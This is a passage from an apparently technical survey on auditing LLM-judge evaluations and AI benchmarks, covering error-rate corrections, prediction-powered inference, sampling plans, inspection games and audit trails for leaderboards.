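Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large random samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen one. The variance is

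*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + [(1 − θ)α + θ(1 − *s*) − (*q* − θ)²]/*m*,

where *m* is the number of labelled responses. For the judge in the example, 200 random labels give a standard error of 2.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction has a standard error of 2.8 points with the same sample, slightly more than the 2.7 above because a random sample would contain about 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

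estimated score = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted among all responses − share accepted in the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. The weight λ that minimises the variance approaches zero as the discrimination gap does, so a poor judge does little harm. In the example, the best weight is about 0.78, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

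The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but it still works if the share of right answers changes. Prediction-powered inference works however the judge errs, but the labelled responses must be a random sample of the ones under test. Suppose the tester reuses labels from a set where only half the answers were right. On that set, the same judge's average verdict is too high by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 7.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract this from 70% and give 62.5%, about 4 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 66.7%.

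Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels for every model. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ is adapted to reuse one model's labels for another, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula and has the same weakness. With separate labels, PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's comparisons. In biology it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Its interval started at 5.9 points, so it did not include the correct value.

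### When the labels are wrong too

These methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people mislabel 5% of each. They label 140 answers as wrong, of which 95 are wrong and 45 are right. A perfect judge accepts those 45, so its measured false-positive rate is 45 out of 140, or 32%, even though it made no errors. For a strong model, even a few bad labels can account for most of the measured rate.

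Testers usually check labels by having two people work independently and counting how often they agree. Plain agreement looks impressive when nearly all the answers are right, because two people who almost always say "right" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

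Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 responses correct and agree on 90 responses. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had marked half of the responses correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. The labellers may be equally careful in both cases, so kappa values from benchmarks with different shares of correct answers aren't directly comparable.

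Agreement also can't show that the labels are correct. In the rubric study by Peng and colleagues, two groups of people agreed on 90.4% of cases. If the groups erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 5% of the time, since 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 is roughly the 9.6% on which they disagreed. If both tended to miss the same subtle mistakes, their error rates were higher, and no measure of agreement would show this.

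Choi and colleagues show how to correct a judge's measured error rates for labelling errors. The tester needs the labellers' error rates, which can be estimated from a smaller set that experts have labelled carefully. Among items with the same correct label, the judge's errors must also be independent of the labellers' errors. A judge that accepts the same plausible mistakes as the labellers will look better than it is, even after the correction.

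### Error rates from verdicts alone

A latent-class model estimates error rates without labels. It treats the truth about each response as a hidden variable and infers it from the pattern of repeated verdicts. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described this approach in 1979.

Suppose a judge marks every response ten times, and each verdict is an independent draw with *s* = 0.95 and α = 0.20. Most right responses then collect nine or ten acceptances and most wrong ones collect about two, so the counts form two clusters. The size of the upper cluster gives θ, and the positions of the two clusters give *s* and α. Formally, the probability that a response collects *k* acceptances in *N* verdicts is

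(1 − θ) × Bin(*k*; *N*, α) + θ × Bin(*k*; *N*, *s*),

where Bin is the binomial probability of *k* successes. There are three unknowns, so the method needs at least three verdicts per response. It also has to assume that *s* is greater than α. Otherwise the same counts could come from a judge that is usually wrong, with the two clusters swapped.

The model's weak point is its assumption that draws are independent. A judge that misreads a response once will probably misread it again, and a wrong answer that it accepts ten times out of ten lands in the upper cluster, where the judge's consistent error is counted as accuracy.

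Zhang and Martinez measured how much this distorts the results. They had seven open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, judge whether responses agreed with a reference answer. The 250 responses came from two parts of VerifyBench, a human-labelled benchmark for checkers. Each model gave ten verdicts per response under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark part.

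On the part where half of the responses were right, the correlation between two verdicts on the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts on a response therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more verdicts hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would give no more information than two independent ones.

The binomial model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate excluded the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations. The model also underestimated the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates every time, typically by 0.31. A judge with error rates of 20% and 25% could therefore appear almost perfect.

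Zhang and Martinez propose a model that allows for the correlation by giving each response its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. These probabilities average *s* for right responses and α for wrong ones, and one extra parameter describes how much they vary. Estimating that parameter requires more verdicts per response. With four, two different sets of error rates can fit the verdicts equally well, but five are enough in almost every case.

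On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new intervals contained the true false-positive rate in 19 of 21 combinations. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they often did little more than place the rate in one half of the scale. On the harder part, they contained the true rate in only 12 of 21 combinations. Most of the misses there came from judges that had no reference answer and accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones, which breaks the assumption that *s* is greater than α.

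The new model also underestimates the total error rate at the high correlations that real judges show. In simulations with a true total of 0.25, its estimates were nearly unbiased at correlations up to 0.25, but too low by about 0.10 at a correlation of 0.75 and by about 0.19 at 0.90. With the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced part. Zhang and Martinez used a quicker fitting method in the simulations than on the real verdicts, so the errors on real verdicts may differ somewhat in size.

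Using different models as judges instead of repeating one doesn't guarantee independence either, since Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

A few human labels fix much of this. Zhang and Martinez simulated 500 responses with ten verdicts each and revealed the true labels for 50 of them, chosen at random. For a judge with a discrimination gap of 0.75, their model with labels estimated the share of right answers with an error of 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for prediction-powered inference and 6.8 for the 50 labels alone. The comparison favours their model because they generated the data from it.

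For a judge with a gap of 0.20, the errors were 6.4, 8.9 and 6.5 points. The judge's verdicts added almost nothing to the labels. Prediction-powered inference did worse than ignoring the judge because the original version of the method always gives the verdicts full weight. The labels also didn't help the model identify which of the other 450 responses were right.

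## How much auditing is enough, and what does it cost?

People have to re-examine some of a checker's verdicts to measure its error rates, and some of a benchmark's items to find out whether the benchmark is sound. Both are audits, and a stricter audit usually costs more.

An audit can be made stricter by lowering the fault rate it tolerates, for example from 5% of items to 1%, or by raising the chance that it catches a batch with more faults than that. The auditor also has to limit how often good work fails, because a small sample that rarely passes bad work will often fail good work. Failing a batch over a single fault, for example, rejects a lot of good work.

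### Fifty-nine clean items

Suppose an auditor draws *n* items at random from a large benchmark and finds no wrong reference answers. The equation behind the rule of three, (1 − *p*)^*n* = δ, gives the sample size needed to rule out a share *p* of wrong answers, where δ is the accepted risk of passing a benchmark that bad:

*n* = ln δ / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* and δ are both 5%, the result is 58.4, so 59 clean items rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 clean items, the same number as for a judge's false-positive rate.

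Raising certainty from 95% to 99% increases the required sample much less than ruling out a fault rate of 1% instead of 5%. To rule out a 5% fault rate, the auditor needs 59 items for 95% certainty and 90 for 99%. To rule out a 1% rate, the auditor needs 299 and 459. The size of the benchmark hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong answer in the sample. If they notice only 80% of them, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample has to grow to 74. Seeded errors can help to estimate the share that the auditor notices.

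### The price of allowing no faults

A benchmark with 1% wrong answers is good by current standards, but it would fail the 59-item audit 45% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^59 = 0.45. Factories have long dealt with this problem through acceptance sampling, which allows a few faults in a larger sample. If the auditor checks 181 items and allows up to four wrong answers, a benchmark with 1% wrong answers fails only 3.6% of the time, and one with 5% passes 4.9% of the time.

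An audit plan's operating-characteristic curve shows how often the plan passes a batch at each true fault rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans.

| True fault rate | 59 items, no faults allowed | 299 items, no faults allowed | 181 items, up to four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% passed | 22% passed | 99.8% passed |
| 1% | 55% | 5% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 0.01% | 37% |
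| 5% | 5% | Almost never | 5% |

An ideal plan would pass every benchmark below the tolerated fault rate and fail every one above it. The curve for 181 items comes closer to this than the curve for 59, but it still leaves a wide range around 2% or 3% where the outcome is largely luck. To narrow that range enough to separate 1% from 2%, with both risks at 5%, an auditor would need about 1,550 items. The 299-item plan is so strict that it would fail nearly four out of five benchmarks with a fault rate of only 0.5%.

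### Stopping when the answer is clear

Checking a full sample of 181 items is wasteful if three of the first eight are faulty. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, lets the auditor review the results after each item and stop once they are clear enough.

The test keeps a running total that compares a fault rate of 5% with one of 1%. Each faulty item adds ln 5, or 1.609, because it is five times as likely at the 5% rate. Each sound item adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041, because it is slightly less likely at that rate. The auditor fails the batch when the total rises to ln 19, or 2.94, and passes it when the total falls to −2.94. These limits keep the risk of failing a batch with a 1% fault rate, and the risk of passing one with a 5% rate, at about 5% each.

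With these limits, a batch passes if the first 72 items are all sound. One fault delays the pass until item 112. The batch fails if two of the first eight items are faulty, or three of the first 48. On average, the test takes about 112 items for a batch with 1% faults and about 79 for one with 5%, compared with 181 under the fixed plan. If the true rate is between 1% and 5%, a single audit can take well over 181 items.

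Wald's limits account for checking the results repeatedly, but an improvised rule doesn't. Suppose an auditor uses the 59-item plan and retests every failed benchmark once, with 59 new items. A benchmark with 5% faults then passes 9.5% of the time instead of 4.9%.

### Ten reviews for every problem kept

These plans count items, but one difficult item can take several people a long time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened bug-fixing problems for the benchmark. Each of the 1,699 problems got three reviews, making 5,097 in total, or about ten for each of the 500 problems kept. To be accepted, the reviewers had to pass a known-answer test built from 50 problems that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled.

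Three reviewers rated the severity of each problem's faults from 0 to 3, and only the highest rating counted. One serious flag was therefore enough to remove a problem, and 68.3% of the problems were removed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these were good problems. The table compares this one-flag rule with a majority vote, assuming that each reviewer independently flags 70% of bad problems and 10% of good ones.

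| Rule for removing a problem | Bad problems removed | Good problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag out of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two flags out of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |

Removing good problems does little harm if there are plenty to choose from, so the one-flag rule was reasonable. But the reviewers missed more faults than the independent reviewers in this example would have. In its later audit, OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems that had passed. Either each reviewer caught far fewer faults than in the example, or all three tended to miss the same ones.

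That later audit took at least 828 reviews, six for each of the 138 problems it covered. With the same number of reviews, six engineers could have checked every problem in a random sample of 138 from the whole benchmark. This would have given a fair estimate of the overall fault rate but found fewer of the faulty problems. A random sample is therefore enough for an auditor who only wants to accept or reject a benchmark, but repairing one requires searching where faults are likely.

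In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a way to audit SWE-Bench Pro with fewer human reviews. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the whole set. They judged 249 tasks to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. The agents found overly lax tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

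Neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag. If the engineers reviewed a random sample of 59 of these and found all of them sound, it would be very likely that no more than about 22 of the 445 were broken. This would add 295 reviews, and the total would still be less than half the number needed for a full audit.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) have automated more of the search in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their agent examines one task at a time for hidden dependencies, gaps in the specification and faulty grading. The agent is itself a checker, so someone still has to measure what it misses.

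### When does a judge save human labels?

An auditor can estimate a model's true score by having people label a random sample of its responses. Or an LLM judge can mark many responses, with human labels used only to measure and correct the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues worked out when the second method is cheaper.

For a target variance τ² (the square of the standard error), direct labelling takes θ(1 − θ)/τ² labels, where θ is the share of right responses. The judge route, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, takes at least *A*/τ² labels, where

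*A* = [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (*s* − α)².

As before, *s* is the share of right responses the judge accepts, and α is the share of wrong responses it accepts. Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed only if *A* is smaller than θ(1 − θ).

Suppose a model is right two thirds of the time and a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. *A* is then 0.138 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.222, so 124 labels with the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. If the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers instead, *A* rises to 0.315 and the same precision takes 283 labels, more than with no judge, even though this judge's verdict is still correct 83% of the time.

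Verdicts also cost money. If a verdict costs *c*_L and a human label *c*_H, the judge route is cheaper when

(√*A* + √(*D* × *c*_L/*c*_H))² < θ(1 − θ),

where *D* is *q*(1 − *q*)/(*s* − α)² and *q* is the share of all responses the judge accepts. The target precision cancels out, so asking for a more precise score doesn't change which route is cheaper. For the better judge above, a verdict has to cost less than 2.7% of the price of a label. At one cent per verdict, people would have to charge at least 37 cents per label.

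Choi and colleagues then tested real judges. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and each judged the other seven models' answers, which made 56 pairs and 413,562 verdicts. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, the judge saved labels in none.

The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced the labels needed by 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct almost as often.

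For the six pairs that saved labels, the judge began to save money once a human label cost between $0.09 and $21.55, depending on the pair. For four of the six, this break-even price was below one dollar, so a judge would save money with almost any expert labeller. The estimates leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judge, so they understate the cost of using one.

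Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to judges in general. The judges didn't see the reference answers, and comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than deciding whether it is right without one. The Rogan–Gladen correction also wastes information, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of right answers in the labelled sample.

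PPI++ combines the judge's verdicts with the audit labels. With unlimited verdicts, it needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as a direct audit, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, for a model that is right 41% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen correction would need about four times as many labels as a direct audit, while PPI++ would need about 20% fewer. PPI++ must estimate its weight from the same labels, which adds error when there are few of them. Still, the result of 6 pairs out of 56 is better evidence against the Rogan–Gladen correction than against using judges.

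### Which responses to label

Auditors can also get more information from each label in a direct audit through stratified sampling, which divides the responses into groups and samples from each one separately. Choi and colleagues did this in simulated audits of GPT-5.5, grouping responses by confidence. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the auditor samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size.

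When 200 labels were divided among groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.46 points. Dividing the labels equally, which gives small groups too many, raised the error to 4.56 points. An ideal division reached 2.41 points, but it would require knowing in advance how much correctness varies within each group.

A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.76 points. Stratifying in proportion to size therefore saves about a fifth of the labels, a modest but useful reduction. Giving each group an equal share makes the audit less precise than ignoring the groups, and its 200 labels give only about as much precision as 75 random ones.

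### Audits only where the judge is unsure

Selective audits could save more money when the aim is to choose between systems. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies managers who must pick the best of several customer-service set-ups. An LLM judge scores every case for about $0.01 each, and managers can also buy human reviews for about $0.20 each.

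A manager who relies on the judge alone can pick the wrong set-up, however many cases it scores, because the judge may favour one set-up's style. Reviewing mainly the uncertain cases brings back verification bias. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 cases. Its scores are on average 20 points too high in the 200 uncertain cases and 2 points too high in the 800 clear ones. The manager reviews half of the uncertain cases and 5% of the clear ones, 140 in total.

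The average error in those 140 reviews is 14.9 points, but the average over all 1,000 cases is 5.6. Weighting the reviews corrects the difference, as it did for accepted and rejected responses. Each reviewed uncertain case counts twice and each reviewed clear case counts 20 times, so the weighted average is (100 × 20 × 2 + 40 × 2 × 20)/1,000, or 5.6 points. The method works only if every case has some chance of review, however confident the judge is. At the prices above, the scores and reviews cost $38, compared with $200 for reviewing every case.

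Ao and colleagues combine this correction with early stopping. Their algorithm sends more reviews to the set-ups where the judge is least reliable, and stops when the leader's interval no longer overlaps with the others. Like Wald's test, the intervals allow for checking the results repeatedly as data comes in. In a task of sorting support tickets, the algorithm cut audit costs by about 90% and chose the right model in all 40 trials, though that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

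This is consistent with the poor results for judges on MMLU-Pro. Choi and colleagues wanted to know each model's score to a given precision, whereas a manager who only wants the best set-up can stop early if one is far ahead. With verdicts at $0.01 and reviews at $0.20, a Rogan–Gladen estimate would cost about 16% more than direct labelling, even with the better of the two example judges above.

### If the audited party can gain by cheating

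So far, faults have been accidents. Suppose instead that a contractor checks the reference answers in a benchmark and could save $100,000 per batch by skipping most of the work. The client audits a share *a* of the batches, an audit detects careless work with probability *d*, and a contractor who fails pays a penalty *F*. If *G* is the gain, cheating doesn't pay when

*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

With audits of 10% of the batches and a detection probability of 80%, the penalty has to be at least $100,000/(0.10 × 0.80), or $1.25 million. This assumes that the contractor keeps the $100,000 even when caught. If the client can also recover that money, the penalty can be $100,000 lower.

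In 1968, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that heavier penalties can make up for less frequent checks, and vice versa. Each audit costs money, while threatening a penalty costs almost nothing. The client could therefore audit only 1% of the batches and raise the penalty to $12.5 million, keeping a cheat's expected loss the same. But a contractor with $1 million can't lose more than that, so raising the penalty above $1 million adds no deterrence, and the client has to audit more often.

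False alarms limit penalties too, because honest contractors also fail audits. If an audit wrongly fails honest work with probability *f*, cheating raises the chance of a penalty only by *a*(*d* − *f*), and the condition becomes

*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*.

The term in brackets is a discrimination gap, like an answer checker's. Suppose careful work has a 1% fault rate, careless work has a 5% fault rate, and the client audits one batch in ten. The table applies two of the earlier sampling plans to this case.

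| Audit plan | Careful work failed | Careless work failed | Smallest penalty that deters | Average penalty per batch for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 items, no faults allowed | 45% | 95% | $1.98 million | $89,000 |
| 181 items, up to four faults | 3.6% | 95% | $1.09 million | $4,000 |

Under the first plan, an honest contractor loses almost as much in penalties as a dishonest one saves by cheating, and few would accept such a contract. Checking the 122 extra items per audit costs little by comparison. Becker's trade of less frequent audits for a higher penalty leaves the honest contractor's average loss the same, but concentrates it in rare penalties large enough to ruin the contractor.

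### Why audits should be unpredictable

Audits on a fixed schedule can fail because the contractor can predict them. If the client audits every tenth batch, the contractor can work carefully on that one and neglect the other nine. Auditing each batch with a 10% probability costs the same on average, but any batch might be checked. The client also shouldn't rule out two audits in a row, since the contractor could then cheat safely right after an audit.

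Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. If the client always audits, the contractor stays honest and the audits waste money. If the client then stops auditing, the contractor cheats. The only stable outcome is for the client to audit at random and the contractor to cheat at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

The contractor is indifferent between careful and careless work when the deterrence condition is only just met, so the client audits with probability *G*/(*dF*) if false alarms are negligible. The client is indifferent about auditing when an audit costs as much as it saves on average. Suppose an audit costs $19,000, catches careless work 95% of the time and saves the client $400,000 when it does. The contractor then does careless work on $19,000/(0.95 × $400,000), or 5%, of the batches.

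Doubling the penalty in this game halves the number of audits, but the contractor still cheats on 5% of the batches, because that share depends only on the client's costs and savings. The client does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. If the contractor believes that audits will continue at slightly above the deterrent rate even when they never find any cheating, it always does better by being honest.

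### Random checks on a training run

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies random checks to companies that fine-tune language models for clients. Such a company could skip some training steps, change the settings or use data the client never approved. Under this system, the company records every step, saves the full training state at regular intervals and seals the records with cryptographic fingerprints. After the records are sealed, the auditor picks steps at random, reruns them from the nearest saved state and checks whether the results match exactly.

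Suppose the company altered 5 of 100 steps. If the auditor checks *s* steps at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered step is

1 − C(95, *s*)/C(100, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* steps from *n*. For *s* = 37 this is 90.7%. The formula for a large benchmark would have asked for 45 checks. Fewer are enough here because the auditor never checks the same step twice, so each clean check makes an altered step among the rest more likely.

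The system tries to reduce the number of checks needed by ranking steps by suspicion. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the most unusual changes in the loss or the model's parameters. When the company had multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps, this group included two of them, and the auditor needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of a hit. When the company had skipped five updates, the group included none of them, and the auditor needed 46 checks, nine more than without ranking.

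Cutting the number of checks by 68%, from 37 to 12, reduced the median audit time by only 49%, from 265 seconds to 135, because a single check can require rerunning several earlier steps. With 46 checks, the audit took 365 seconds, 38% longer than random checking.

In practice, an auditor faces a larger risk than these figures suggest, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks after they knew which steps were altered. Suppose the auditor trusts the ranking and plans 12 checks, but the suspicious group contains none of the updates the company skipped. Ten of the checks then find nothing, and the chance of a hit falls from 91.5% to 11%. Twelve random checks would have had a 48% chance. The company also supplies the records behind the ranking, so it could try to make altered steps look ordinary. A cautious auditor would first run enough random checks to deter cheating and use the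 ranking only for extra ones.

To make exact reruns possible, the company also has to use slower, fully repeatable calculations. These and the record-keeping together added 13% to 50% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Xia and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty would be needed to deter cheating under such checks, assuming a caught company also loses its gain. With 10 random checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance of catching a single altered step is 5%, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. It must be more than 3.4 times the gain for five altered steps and more than 1.45 times for ten. Fraud that alters only a few steps is therefore hard to deter unless its gain is also small. No company in the study faced a real penalty, so the deterrent effect is calculated rather than observed.

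### A published audit trail

Outsiders can't run any of these calculations on a leaderboard unless they know who checked its items and what they found. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some items are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score on those.

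Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. He wants companies' internal benchmarks held to the same standard of disclosure. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contains or how it was vetted.

Parts of such a trail would take very little work. OpenAI already has the labels, so it could rescore a model by counting passes on only the tasks that OpenAI's engineers didn't consider broken. For SWE-Bench Pro, that would leave 482 of the 731 tasks and raise the standard error of an 80% score only from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

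A new review is more expensive. If one engineer's review of one task costs $100, the 1,430 reviews of flagged tasks cost $143,000, and reviewing a random 59 of the unflagged tasks adds about $30,000. Having five engineers review every task would cost about $366,000. The makers pay for this review once per benchmark, but each new model needs new checks for leaks and checker errors. Labelling 200 responses per model at $100 each would add $600,000 for a leaderboard of 30 models. Cheaper labels, a good judge, or checking only the models near the top would reduce that cost.

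Publishing the whole audit trail immediately could also damage the benchmark. For example, one task in SWE-bench Verified needs a function called `get_annotation` but doesn't say so, and later models could learn this from a published list of unstated requirements. The makers could instead add the missing requirement to the task description, or keep the detailed labels private until they retire the benchmark. If they keep the labels private, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the first scores, so that outsiders can later confirm that the labels haven't changed.
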